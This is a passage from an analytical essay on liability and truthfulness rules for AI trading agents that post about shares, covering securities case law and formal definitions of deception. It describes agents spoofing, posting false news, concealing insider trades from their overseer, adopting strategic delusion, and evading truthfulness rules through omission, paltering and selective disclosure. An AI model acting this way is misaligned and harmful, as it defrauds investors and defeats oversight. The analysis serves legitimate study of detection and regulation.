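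"Ought to have known" doesn't require any awareness. A court can ask whether a reasonable person in the speaker's position would have realised that the information was false.

Prosecutors can often find intent in the instructions someone gave for conventional trading software. A Chicago jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing in 2015, after his programmer testified that Coscia had wanted software whose large orders would act as a decoy. Byrd's Q-learning agent learned to spoof from a reward for profit, without any such instruction.

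US law is closer to the European test than scienter alone suggests. "Reasonable ground to believe" in section 9(a)(4) comes close to a negligence standard, although the speaker must also have meant to induce trading. Investors can sue under section 9 only if the defendant took part willfully. The SEC can also use section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act of 1933, which bans obtaining money through an untrue statement when offering or selling securities. *Aaron* established that the SEC doesn't have to prove scienter under that section, so negligence is enough. The section fits a pump and dump, which ends in a sale, but fits less well when a short seller publishes false bad news, because he has already sold and afterwards only buys.

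### A false post that nobody wrote or read

Suppose a firm tells an agent to maximise profit and gives it a brokerage account and a social-media account in the firm's name. The agent buys 1,000 shares in a small company and falsely posts that the company has won a large contract. As in the 1,000-share example, the price rises by $0.15, and the agent sells, making the firm $130. No employee wrote or read the post.

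Most elements of a Rule 10b-5(b) case would be easy to prove, because the post was false, investors would care about the contract, and the firm was trading the shares. But courts usually judge a company's scienter by the state of mind of the employees who made or approved the statement, and no employee made or approved this one.

Some courts let plaintiffs infer a company's scienter without naming a particular employee. In a 2008 opinion in the *Tellabs* case, the federal appeals court in Chicago imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. The court reasoned that officials who knew it was false must have approved so dramatic an announcement, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a post that nobody approved.

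The SEC or an investor would do better to argue that the firm was reckless in how it ran the agent. The agent could write almost anything, and the firm told it to make as much money as possible, let it post without review and let it trade the shares it was writing about. Whether a court would find this reckless probably depends on what warnings the firm had. If its own tests had produced false posts, or a reader had complained about one the month before, the danger was hard to miss. A firm whose agent had posted accurately for a year has a decent defence, because although it may have been careless, it had no particular reason to expect this post.

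Not having read the post would help the firm much less under Article 12(1)(c). A reasonable firm would presumably know what it publishes about shares it is trading, and checking the company's announcements would have cast doubt on the contract. Having thousands of automated posts to read seems a weak excuse, since the firm chose to publish that many.

A false claim is harder to punish if careful checking would not have exposed it. If the agent relied on a forged document good enough to fool an experienced analyst, the firm could say that it had no way of knowing, although readers lose just as much. Even under the European test, then, only some false statements are punishable.

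### Who made the statement?

These laws apply to people and companies, not software, so a court has to decide whose statement the post was. In the leading US case, *Janus* (2011), Janus Capital Management had helped draft prospectuses, the documents that describe a fund to investors, for mutual funds it advised. Investors sued, claiming the prospectuses were misleading. According to SCOTUSblog's *Janus Capital Group, Inc. v. First Derivative Traders*, the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the adviser was not liable in a private suit under Rule 10b-5 because it had not made the statements.

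The Court treated as the maker whoever has "ultimate authority" over a statement, meaning the power to decide what it says, whether it goes out at all and in what form. Gibson Dunn's *Janus Capital Group Inc. v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), a memo by the lawyers for the adviser in the case, quotes this definition from the opinion. Cooley's *Supreme Court Limits 10b-5 Liability to Companies and Company Officials* notes that the decision treats a person's name on a statement as strong evidence that the person made it.

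*Lorenzo* (2019) covers people who pass on someone else's false statement. Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, e-mailed investors false claims, supplied by his boss, about a company's assets. His boss had the final say over the content, so Lorenzo was not the maker of the statements. NYU's *Lorenzo v. SEC* explains that the Supreme Court held, six to two, that someone who spreads false statements with intent to defraud can still be liable under parts (a) and (c) of the rule.

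The firm that deploys an agent appears to be the maker of its posts under the *Janus* test, which concerns who has authority over a statement. The firm can restrict what the agent writes about, delete a post or close the account, and the post above about the contract carried its name. It still has this authority when it leaves the writing to software, even if nobody exercised it over that post. It would also keep this authority if the agent posted anonymously.

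A model developer is in a position like the adviser's in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2010), and probably a safer one. Its model drafted the words, but the firm decided to connect the model to a social-media account. *Lorenzo* wouldn't apply unless the developer intended to defraud investors. Investors can't sue the developer merely for helping, because this part of the Exchange Act doesn't allow private suits for aiding and abetting, as *Janus* notes. The SEC can sue anyone who knowingly or recklessly assists someone else's violation, but if the firm lacked scienter, there may be no Rule 10b-5 violation to assist. All this would change if the developer ran the agent itself and controlled the account it posted from.

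A retail customer who connects an assistant to her brokerage and social-media accounts is probably the maker too, since she owns the accounts and can disconnect them. She is less likely than a trading firm to have scienter, especially if she only wanted help with her savings and didn't expect the assistant to post about shares. But if she realises that the post is false and shares it with her followers to move the price, she has done much the same as Lorenzo. Her broker normally has no authority over the post.

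The European text refers to the person who made the dissemination and has no equivalent of the *Janus* test. When that person is a company, Article 12(4) extends liability, in accordance with national law, to the people who took part in the decision to carry out the activity. An executive who let the agent post without review might argue that he decided only to run the agent and so took no part in a decision to announce a contract.

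### Does the law need to change?

In *Agentic AI And Securities Law*, Hall (2026) extends his concern about human intent to manipulation, a doctrine that "has always been built around an actor whose intent is to mislead the market" (quoted by his law firm, Davis Polk, in *Agentic AI and securities law*, 2026). He also worries about systems that coordinate without any agreement between the firms that deploy them, as the algorithms in Dou's simulations did.

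In the last article of the series (summarised in Davis Polk, 2026), Hall expects that the important question will become which system produced an outcome and who is responsible for putting it into the market. He wants Congress to act promptly, in contrast to the trial-and-error enforcement that US regulators used for crypto.

Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, agrees with much of this diagnosis but prefers enforcement. According to The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation*, he thinks that laws written for people with bad intentions are hard to apply to opaque algorithms, which have no guilty state of mind. He also expects technology to keep changing faster than legislation. He wants the SEC and the Justice Department to seek higher penalties from brokers, asset managers and similar firms for AI-related misconduct, and to show leniency to those that tried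 to prevent it. A "culpability score", modelled on the one in federal sentencing guidelines, would determine the amount. Critics of regulating through enforcement object that it leaves firms uncertain and can lead to unequal punishment for the same violation. Lin responds that regulators should also publish clear guidance.

Such a score would give firms a reason to supervise their agents. But it determines how much a liable firm pays, not whether the firm is liable, so it doesn't solve the scienter problem. Much of Lin's own summary, *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Market Misconduct* (Temple 10-Q, 2026), is also about people who use AI to produce convincing fakes. Scienter is a smaller obstacle in those cases, because somebody who orders a fake video of a chief executive knows it is fake.

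Others can reasonably argue that existing law is enough, because a company is responsible for what it publishes, whether an employee or a program wrote it, and can't avoid liability by not reading its own posts. On this view, the company was reckless if the danger was obvious, and if the danger was only foreseeable, the SEC can often use the negligence provision of the 1933 act. In a December 2024 advisory, CFTC staff similarly reminded firms that their existing duties apply whether they use AI or any other technology.

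This view seems mostly right for a professional firm facing the SEC over a pump and dump, but it is less convincing for private suits. The usual rule that makes a company liable for its employees requires an employee to have done something wrong, and most courts don't let investors sue under the negligence provision. The view also helps little when the deployer is a retail customer, which is where Hall's case for new legislation is strongest. Such a customer may have been neither reckless nor careless and may have little money to pay for other people's losses.

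### The letter to the SEC

On 23 June 2026, eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins seeking regulatory clarity on agentic AI trading. Foster's office published the letter the next day in *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026).

Foster and Sherman (2026) asked Atkins 13 questions and requested written answers by 31 July. They asked what liability AI developers bear when their agents trade for retail investors, and whether a customer's choice of a third-party agent relieves the broker of any duties. They also asked whether the SEC had analysed whether particular models can comply with the rules on fraud and manipulation, and whether Congress needed to legislate. They complained that brokers' disclaimers about third-party agents leave legal responsibility uncertain.

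One question concerns agents that act on hallucinated information or social-media rumours, but none is directly about agents that publish them. The question on fraud and manipulation could cover an agent's posts, although the letter's suggested safeguards mostly concern orders and money, as brokers' existing controls do.

The SEC does not appear to have published a reply, though it may have answered privately. The month before the letter, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins held up the SEC's treatment of electronic trading systems in the late 1990s as an example, because the agency had given them room to innovate. The lawmakers want him to return to a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' predictive software, which the SEC withdrew in 2025. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) reported in July that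 the SEC and the CFTC were both building governance frameworks for AI.

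## What a truthfulness rule could require

A designer who wants to hold an agent to something like Europe's "ought to have known" test has to specify what the agent ought to have known and which of its sentences can be false, since the rule "the agent must not lie" specifies neither.

### Truthfulness, honesty and negligent falsehoods

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, made the first full attempt to write such a standard for AI systems. They distinguish truthfulness, saying only what is true, from honesty, saying only what one believes. For every statement S, they define:

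- truthful: if the system states S, then S is true
- honest: if the system states S, then it believes S
- undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true

An honest system is truthful if it is also undeluded, but it may not be if its beliefs are wrong. A silent system with correct beliefs counts as honest, undeluded and truthful, so none of these three tests requires an agent to publish bad news about a share it owns.

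Evans and colleagues would rather enforce truthfulness than honesty, partly because a system can become honest by coming to believe its own false claims, which they call strategic delusion. Suppose training rewards a trading agent for profit and punishes it for saying anything it doesn't believe. If false takeover stories are profitable, the agent can earn the most reward by coming to believe them. It would probably then lose money on some of its own trades, but it could avoid this by holding the false belief only while writing the post.

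Honesty is also hard to check. A developer could build a system whose beliefs nobody can identify, or split it so that the part that writes the posts believes them while another part has information showing they are false. Evans and colleagues compare the split system to a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats something that her colleagues know is false.

Nobody can avoid every falsehood, so one proposed standard is to avoid negligent ones. A negligent falsehood is a statement that the AI system should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false, whatever its reason for making it. In one version of the test, evaluators score the statement's accuracy from 0 to 1, using everything that has since come out. A group of benchmark AI systems also scores it, and the statement is negligent if both scores fall below a threshold.

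Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an agent falsely announces that a company has won a contract. The evaluators score the claim 0.02 for truth. If the benchmark systems score it 0.15 on the evidence available at the time, the agent was negligent. If the agent relied on a forgery good enough to have misled the benchmark systems too, they might score the claim 0.85, and the agent was not negligent. The agent is compared with other systems because otherwise a company could excuse its agent's falsehoods by deploying a less capable agent.

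The scores can also set the size of a penalty. Evans and colleagues suggest measuring severity as (1 − accuracy)ᵃ, where a larger exponent gives more weight to the worst falsehoods. With a = 3, a half-truth with an accuracy of 0.5 has a severity of 0.125 and an outright falsehood has a severity of 1, as much as eight half-truths. A designer could use this number to set a separate penalty for statements, which an order-book penalty does not cover.

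Later evidence has mostly strengthened the case for a negligence standard. Evans and colleagues were mainly worried about falsehoods selected because they benefit the speaker. But many of the false claims in Li and colleagues' vending-machine simulations looked careless, and a ban on intentional lies would miss most of these.

Honesty has become somewhat easier to study since 2021. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, cites research that uses a model's internal activity to recover what the model represents as true. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that whether a model deceives strategically or by reflex depends on what it believes, and that researchers still struggle to establish what a model believes.

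Evans and colleagues wrote that a group of human experts could outperform AI on almost all questions, so human evaluators could judge what AI systems said. That assumption is much less safe in 2026, but it matters less for a claim about a contract, because an evaluator mainly needs access to the right records.

### Six kinds of statement about a share

Consider a variation on the 1,000-share example. An agent has bought 1,000 shares in Tarnwell, an imaginary pump maker, at $10 and plans to sell them within the hour. It posts:

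> Tarnwell won a $40 million navy order on Monday. I own 1,000 shares and haven't sold any. I see a 70 percent chance that the shares reach $12 by Friday. They look cheap to me because Tarnwell has no debt. Traders are saying a bigger firm will pay $14 a share. This is huge!

Each sentence is a different kind of statement:

| Statement | What would make it false | When people can find out | Who can tell |
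|---|---|---|---|
| Present fact: the navy order | There is no such order | When somebody announces or denies it | Tarnwell and the navy, later anyone |
| Own trades: 1,000 shares, none sold | The trading record differs | Immediately | The broker and the agent's owner |
| Forecast: 70 percent chance of $12 | No single outcome | After many forecasts have reached their deadlines | Anyone with the forecasts and prices |
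| Opinion: the shares look cheap | The agent doesn't think so, or a fact it gives is wrong | The fact immediately, the belief perhaps never | Anyone with the accounts; for the belief, at best someone who can examine the agent |
| Rumour: traders are saying $14 | Nobody is saying it, or no bid is coming | The first immediately, the second later | Anyone who finds the posts; the two companies |
| Tone: "This is huge!" | Nothing definite | Never | Nobody |

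Even a statement about the present can be ambiguous. "Won an order" could mean that the navy signed a contract or that it only chose Tarnwell for final negotiations. Evans and colleagues suggest scoring the truth of each meaning and weighting it by how likely readers are to understand the sentence that way. Suppose the navy has only chosen Tarnwell for negotiations. If 80 percent of readers think a contract was signed and 20 percent understand the sentence correctly, it scores 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

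Claims about the agent's own trades are the easiest to check, if somebody compares the post with the brokerage record. Models sometimes conceal things about their trades. Shkolnikov describes an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4, playing an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and then avoided telling its fictional boss about it. He objects that the prompt supplied the role and the pressure to perform, so the experiment doesn't show that the model formed a deceptive goal on its own. That is a reasonable point about the source of the deception, but the boss still received a misleading report.

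If the post had said "I'm holding these until Christmas", it would have contained a promise. Evans and colleagues would probably treat a broken promise as a negligent falsehood unless something unexpected made it much harder to keep.

A rumour contains two claims, that people are saying something and that what they are saying is true. During the tariff scare of April 2025, an account that wrote "people are reporting a 90-day pause" would have been right about the reports, even though the White House adviser had said no such thing. Evans and colleagues would let a system state nearly any view if it expressed enough doubt and perhaps also mentioned the consensus. This works better in science than in markets, where a takeover story labelled "unconfirmed" can still move the price and there is usually no consensus to mention.

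### When an opinion counts as false

US courts have had to decide when an opinion can be false. In *Omnicare* (2015), a pharmacy company had told investors in its share offering documents that it believed it was obeying the law. The government later sued the company over payments from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares argued that the opinion was an untrue statement of fact because it had turned out to be wrong.

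The Supreme Court rejected that argument, but it identified other ways an opinion can create liability. Its example is a chief executive who says, "I believe our TVs have the highest resolution available." If she believes this, her statement is true even if a competitor's TVs are better. If she knows about the better TVs, she has misstated her own belief. If she adds that her company uses a patented technology its competitors lack, she has also made a factual claim that could be false.

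An opinion can also mislead by leaving out facts about its basis. A company that says "We believe our conduct is lawful" may mislead investors if it never asked a lawyer, or if its lawyers disagreed. But it doesn't have to disclose every doubt. The Court thought a company could leave out a single junior lawyer's objection if six senior colleagues had approved the practice.

Suppose Tarnwell's accounts show $30 million of loans and the agent's own model values the shares at $9.50. Then "The shares look cheap to me because Tarnwell has no debt" contains a false fact and an insincere opinion. It may also mislead readers about its basis, depending on where it appears. The Court said investors don't expect casual, baseless judgments in formal filings, though people make them in daily life. A research note therefore implies more investigation than a chat message does. Justice Scalia, who agreed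 only in part, thought an opinion implies a reasonable basis only in special cases, such as when an expert speaks as an expert. An agent that presents itself as a stock analyst might meet even his narrower test.

*Omnicare* doesn't directly govern such posts. According to the law firm note CMS's *Omnicare*, the case arose under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the registration statements that companies file with the SEC and doesn't require intent. An investor who sues over a social-media post under Rule 10b-5 must prove scienter. A designer can still borrow the Court's questions about sincerity, embedded facts and basis, but the question about sincerity again raises the problem of finding out what an agent believes.

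### Four rules and one post

A designer could test four rules based on these ideas. In each, t is the time of publication, and "factual claims" covers claims about companies, prices, trades and what others have said, but not about the agent's own beliefs.

1. Literal truth: every factual claim in the statement is true at t. In the negligent version, a claim breaks the rule only if the evaluators and the benchmark systems both score it below the threshold.
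2. Sources: for every factual claim, the agent's log contains a document, saved before t, that supports the claim. Posts from accounts under the same control don't count.
3. Confidence: every forecast names an event, a deadline and a probability p. That probability is within 0.05 of q, the estimate that the agent logged before drafting the post. Across all forecasts that have reached their deadlines, the average of (p − y)² stays below a set limit, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.
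4. Reader beliefs: take any claim that would matter to an investor and that the agent considers less than 10 percent likely to be true. The agent must not predict that more readers will believe it after the post than after silence.

To apply them to the Tarnwell post, suppose that the navy order is false. The agent believed a trade blog that reported the order, although the navy had already announced that another firm had won it. The agent does own 1,000 shares. It puts the chance that the shares reach $12 by Friday at 5 percent. It has read the accounts that list the loans. It has saved three posts about the takeover but considers a bid only 2 percent likely.

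| Rule | What it catches | Innocent posts it would also block | Information required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal truth | The navy order, "no debt" | Claims based on a convincing forgery (strict version only) | The facts, some of which only Tarnwell may have |
| Sources | "No debt" | Original findings that no document states | The agent's log, and whether each document supports the claim |
| Confidence | The 70 percent forecast | Good forecasts after an unlucky run | The agent's estimates, and the outcomes of many forecasts |
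| Reader beliefs | The forecast, "no debt", the takeover rumour, perhaps the tone | Accurate news that a few readers will misunderstand | The agent's beliefs, and readers' beliefs with and without the post |

The broadest rule, which concerns reader beliefs, doesn't cover the false navy order because the agent believes the blog. The source rule doesn't cover it either, because the blog is a source. A designer could exclude unreliable blogs, but somebody would have to decide which sources are reliable.

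The score in the confidence rule is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts in which lower is better. If the agent's real estimate is q and it states p, its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is lowest when p = q. On the Tarnwell forecast the agent can expect a score of about 0.47, compared with 0.05 if it had stated its real estimate. But spread over 100 forecasts, this one exaggeration raises the average by only about 0.004, which nobody would notice.

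Evans and colleagues describe a similar loophole in calibration. A system is calibrated if, for example, 90 percent of the claims it calls 90 percent likely turn out to be true. It can assign 90 percent to nine obvious truths and one strategic falsehood and still be perfectly calibrated. A trading agent could do this by giving the same 90 percent to nine forecasts that the exchange will open the next day and to one false takeover story.

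That is why the rule also compares p with an estimate the agent logged before drafting the post. If the agent is asked later what it believed, its answer may be an invention. Shkolnikov illustrates this with a model that secretly "chooses" a number from 1 to 10 and reveals it several turns later. Repeated runs can be identical up to the final question and still end in different numbers, so the number can't have been fixed earlier. An agent might still log a false estimate, but its orders can be used as a rough check. It would be odd for an agent that really saw a 70 percent chance of $12 to sell everything at $10.15 within the hour.

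Now suppose that the designer trains the agent on the first three rules and it learns to drop the sentences that break them:

> I own 1,000 shares and haven't sold any. The shares look cheap to me. Traders are saying a bigger firm will pay $14. This is huge!

This version passes all three. It omits the agent's plan to sell, which is a form of selective disclosure, and its insincere opinion passes because it contains no outside fact or probability. The post would probably move the price less than the original did, but the agent needs a rise of just over $0.02 to cover its trading costs.

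A rule against posts that the agent expects to give any reader a false belief would stop this manipulation, but it is far too strict as written. Suppose a company called Tarnwell really wins a $2 million order, and the agent predicts that 900 readers of its post will understand the news and 20 will think the order is worth $20 million. The rule would block the post because of those 20 readers. A designer could instead allow any post that makes readers' beliefs more accurate on average, but an agent could then include a profitable lie in a post that also contains several useful truths.

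Evans and colleagues propose that a user who suspects an answer is misleading should ask follow-up questions, such as whether a knowledgeable third party would consider it misleading. They call this truthfulness amplification. An investor could ask the agent whether it plans to sell today. If it does, a truthfulness rule would require it to say so or refuse to answer. Follow-up questions do not protect a trading program that buys within seconds of reading the post.

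### Formal definitions of deception

The rule on reader beliefs comes closest to a ban on deception. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) restates a formal definition of deception that Ward and colleagues published in 2023. Under this definition, a speaker S deceives a target T about a claim φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes φ although it is false, and S does not believe φ.

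The definition describes belief and intent through behaviour, which avoids questions about minds. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true and would act differently if it observed that φ is false. It causes an outcome intentionally if that outcome is its reason for acting as it did. The test is whether an alternative action would have been just as good for the agent if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

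In the 1,000-share example, a false post turns a $20 loss into a $130 profit. If readers were certain to believe the story anyway, the agent could make the same $130 without posting. The agent therefore posted in order to make readers believe the story, so it caused that belief intentionally.

The test has to compare the false note with a truthful one, not just with silence, because the two comparisons can give different answers. Suppose a customer also pays the agent $200 for each research note, so that a false note earns $330 in total. If readers were guaranteed to hold the false belief whatever the agent did, silence would earn only $130, which suggests that the agent wrote the note for the fee. But a truthful note would also earn $330, so the fee doesn't explain why the note was false.

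The definition of deception is narrower than the rule in some ways. An agent that publishes accurate news while expecting a few readers to misunderstand it breaks the rule, but it isn't deceiving them unless their misunderstanding is the reason it published. A lie that nobody believes isn't deception either, but an agent that tells one expecting to be believed still breaks the rule.

In another way, the definition is broader than the rule, because it requires only that the speaker doesn't believe φ, whereas the rule applies only to claims that the agent considers unlikely. For example, an agent might pass on a takeover rumour without checking it, when it will sell within the hour whether or not the rumour is true. Its behaviour doesn't depend on the rumour, so it doesn't meet the definition of believing it. Starace and colleagues call a belief unidentifiable in such a case. A designer could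 close this gap by applying the rule to every claim that the agent has no good reason to believe.

Other definitions don't require intent. *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception as signalling that systematically gives receivers false beliefs that change their actions in the sender's favour. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) includes any output that reliably misleads others, even if the system does so because its own picture of the world is mistaken. That would cover an agent that regularly repeats false claims from unreliable blogs. Ward's definition excludes such an agent because it believes the claims. Neither of the broader definitions seems suited to judging a single post, since "systematically" and "reliably" both refer to a pattern.

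Tone is the hardest case for all of these rules. An agent that controls only the tone of its posts, like the one in Byrd's simulation, complies with the rules on literal truth and sources because enthusiasm is not a factual claim. It also complies with the confidence rule if it gives no probabilities. Even the rule on reader beliefs may not apply, because the agent can learn that cheerful posts are profitable without predicting what readers will believe.

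Researchers can still test whether an agent's tone depends on the facts or on its trading position. In a footnote, Evans and colleagues define a lie more precisely as a falsehood that, across many slightly different situations, would have changed with the speaker's interests but hardly at all with the facts. Shkolnikov proposes a similar comparison for a model that may have traded on inside information. If the model denies trades it made, which protects its gains, but doesn't admit to trades it never made, that benefit probably influenced its answers. A single false denial proves little, because a program that tossed one coin to decide whether to trade and another to decide whether to say it had traded would trade and deny it a quarter of the time.

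The same method works for tone. A tester gives copies of the agent the same news about Tarnwell, assigns some of them 1,000 shares and others a short position, and compares their posts. She then repeats the test with worse news. If the posts become gloomier as the news worsens, the agent is reporting the news. If the owners are cheerful and the short sellers gloomy whatever the news, the agent is choosing its tone to benefit its position. The tester has to assign the positions herself, because an honest agent also tends to own the shares it likes. She also needs a copy of the agent to experiment on, which readers and exchanges normally don't have.

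## Misleading the market with true statements

The shortened Tarnwell post passed three of the four rules because the agent had removed the sentences that broke them. An agent that knows enough about a company can also move the price with a post in which every sentence is true, sincere and well sourced.

### Ten true facts

Suppose the agent has bought 1,000 Tarnwell shares and knows ten facts about the company that other traders have missed. Five are good news and five are bad. If traders learned them, each piece of good news would raise the price by $0.02 and each piece of bad news would lower it by $0.02. The effects cancel out, so the current price is right. The costs are the same as in the 1,000-share example.

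| What the agent publishes | Change in price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| A false post | +$0.15 | $130 |
| The five good facts | +$0.10 | $80 |
| All ten facts | $0 | −$20 |

Selective disclosure is publishing only the facts that favour one's position. A perfectly enforced ban on falsehood costs the agent $50 and leaves it with $80. The people who buy its shares still overpay by $100 in total, compared with $150 after the lie.

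The agent can profit from timing even if it publishes all ten facts. It posts the good ones, sells its shares at the higher price and sells another 1,000 short. Then it posts the bad ones and buys back after the price has fallen by $0.10. Each stage earns $80, and by the evening readers know everything the agent knew. Lying would still earn more, because a liar could also sell short before the company denies his story. The agent makes the price overshoot by initially holding back half of what it knows, whereas in Van Bommel's model of rumours, as Klumpp describes it, the price overshoots only when market noise carries it too far.

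Emphasis has a similar effect. Suppose the agent publishes everything at once, with the good facts in the headline and the bad ones on page nine. If a fifth of readers read that far and the price responds in proportion, the bad facts reduce the rise by only $0.02 and the agent earns $60.

An agent can also mislead the market by repeating one favorable fact often enough. Repetition is harmless if it reaches only people who missed the fact, but some readers may count each repeat as new information. Byrd's reader program would, because it adds up the confidence scores of the posts it samples. If five accounts post the same $0.02 fact and readers respond as though each had found a different one, the price rises by $0.10 and the agent again earns $80. The agent does not claim in any post that the accounts are independent. How strongly real readers would respond is a guess, because the experiments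 on misleading trading agents have mostly used false or altered news.

### True answers that imply something false

Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, study paltering, the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. They distinguish it from lying by omission, in which the speaker passively leaves a listener's mistake uncorrected. Suppose an investor asks an agent whether Tarnwell won the navy order. The agent palters if it knows that Tarnwell didn't win and replies that the navy has bought Tarnwell's pumps for ten years.

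In one of their experiments, 80 students each played the owner of land worth $36 million to $44 million for ordinary housing and over $60 million for commercial development. Research assistants played a buyer who planned a commercial development. The researchers prompted the students to ask directly about the buyer's plans, and the buyer told the truth, lied or paltered. The paltering buyer began, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

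| Buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial development | Lowest price they would accept | Honesty rating once they knew the truth (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

Paltering lowered the sellers' price 85 percent as much as lying did, and the difference could easily be chance. A ban on lies would therefore have done little for these sellers. Asking a direct question didn't protect them either, which is a problem for Evans and colleagues' proposal that users deal with misleading answers by asking more questions. Insisting on a yes-or-no answer might have helped.

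The honesty ratings suggest that paltering, once discovered, damages a reputation nearly as much as lying does. As with lying, the risk of that damage deters only an agent that keeps the same account.

People also seem more willing to palter than to lie. In another experiment, 550 online participants imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start. The buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Given a choice between the truth and a lie, 55 percent lied, while 71 percent paltered when the alternative to the truth was to say that the car had started easily in freezing weather the week before. They did so even though the researchers had given the palter a lower chance of making the sale than the lie. Participants rated the palter as more ethical than the lie. A penalty for false statements would give a trading agent a similar preference without any ethical motive.

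Harvard later concluded that Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, had committed research misconduct in other work, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors on this paper report that she was involved in collecting data only for a preliminary survey of executives, and the fourth doesn't know. The two experiments above therefore seem reasonably trustworthy, though the first is small.

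### When readers treat silence as bad news

Economists have a good argument that selective disclosure shouldn't work. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analysed a salesman whose buyers expect any information he withholds to be unfavourable to his product. Sanford Grossman reached a similar result the same year.

Suppose readers know that there are ten facts about Tarnwell and that the agent knows them all and wants a higher price. An agent that owns shares publishes every good fact it has, so readers conclude that any missing fact is bad instead of assuming it is equally likely to be good. They subtract $0.02 for each missing fact, the price doesn't move, and the agent loses $20, just as if it had published everything. Economists call this unravelling, which is different from the unravelling problem of selling shares one has just bought.

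The argument has several conditions, and an anonymous or automated poster breaks most of them:

| Condition | Does it hold for such a poster? |
|---|---|
| Readers know that the speaker has the information | Rarely, since nobody knows what an anonymous account has read |
| Readers know what there is to disclose | For standard items such as debt, but not for original findings |
| Readers know which way the speaker wants the price to move | Only if it discloses its position |
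| Readers can verify what the speaker publishes | Often, if the facts come from public records |
| Disclosure costs the speaker nothing | Nearly, since a post is almost free |
| Readers notice what is missing | Not if they are programs like Byrd's reader, which only adds up posts |

The first condition matters because truth-telling is no longer an equilibrium when readers are unsure what the speaker knows, as Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017) show in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*. Silence may then mean only that the speaker has no news.

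The ten facts show how much this uncertainty is worth. Let k be the probability, in readers' minds, that the agent knows any given fact. It may be silent about a fact because it doesn't know it or because the fact is bad, and by Bayes' rule each silence then lowers the price by

$0.02 × k / (2 − k).

If k is 1, the agent loses $20, as before. If k is one-half, publishing the five good facts earns $47, and if k is one-fifth, it earns $69. Selection stays profitable until readers are about 89 percent sure that the agent knows each fact.

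A well-known agent that posts under its own name might meet this condition better than a human analyst, because readers could assume that it has read every public filing. Splitting the facts among several accounts would remove the basis for that assumption, since each account would appear to know only one fact.

### Steering readers who reason correctly

Listeners who draw all the right conclusions can still be led to do what the speaker wants. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who must by law report everything his investigation finds but chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call. The judge knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

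If an investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 of every 100 defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that clears 40 of the 70 innocent defendants and reports the other 30 as suspects, along with all 30 guilty ones. Half of these 60 suspects are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. She knows why the prosecutor designed the investigation this way, but she couldn't do better by ignoring its results.

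A trading agent could use the same method on programs that buy only when they estimate at least a 50 percent chance of good news. Suppose they estimate a 30 percent chance that Tarnwell's new pump meets the navy's standard. If they buy, the price rises by $0.15, and otherwise it doesn't change. The agent announces a test of the pump and promises to publish the result.

| Test | Chance that the programs buy | Average profit |
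|---|---|---|
| No test | 0% | −$20 |
| Always gives the right answer | 30% | $25 |
| Passes every good pump and three-sevenths of bad ones | 60% | $70 |

The agent earns $70 on average without saying anything false or hiding a result, but this profit depends on the programs' fixed cut-off. Under Bayes' rule, readers' beliefs after the test must average out to what they were before it. If the price followed the estimated value of the share, the effects of good and bad results would therefore cancel, and the agent would lose $20 on average with any test.

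The method also requires readers to know how the test works and to trust that the agent will publish a failure. An anonymous account that could drop a bad result can't offer that assurance. A poster also doesn't usually know what its readers believed beforehand. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor with this problem and finds the optimal signals for the least favourable starting beliefs when there are only two possibilities, such as guilt and innocence.

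### Half-truths and pure omissions

A true statement can violate US securities law if it omits a material fact and is misleading as a result, under Rule 10b-5(b). In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the rule does not cover silence that makes no statement misleading.

A subsidiary of Macquarie stored a fuel oil containing about 3 percent sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5 percent sulphur limit for ships' fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its shares fell by about 41 percent. Moab Partners, an investor, sued, arguing that SEC regulations had required Macquarie to disclose the threat from the limit.

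A half-truth can support a claim under Rule 10b-5(b), but the Court held unanimously that a pure omission can't, even if another regulation required the disclosure. Justice Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert. The SEC can still enforce its disclosure regulations itself.

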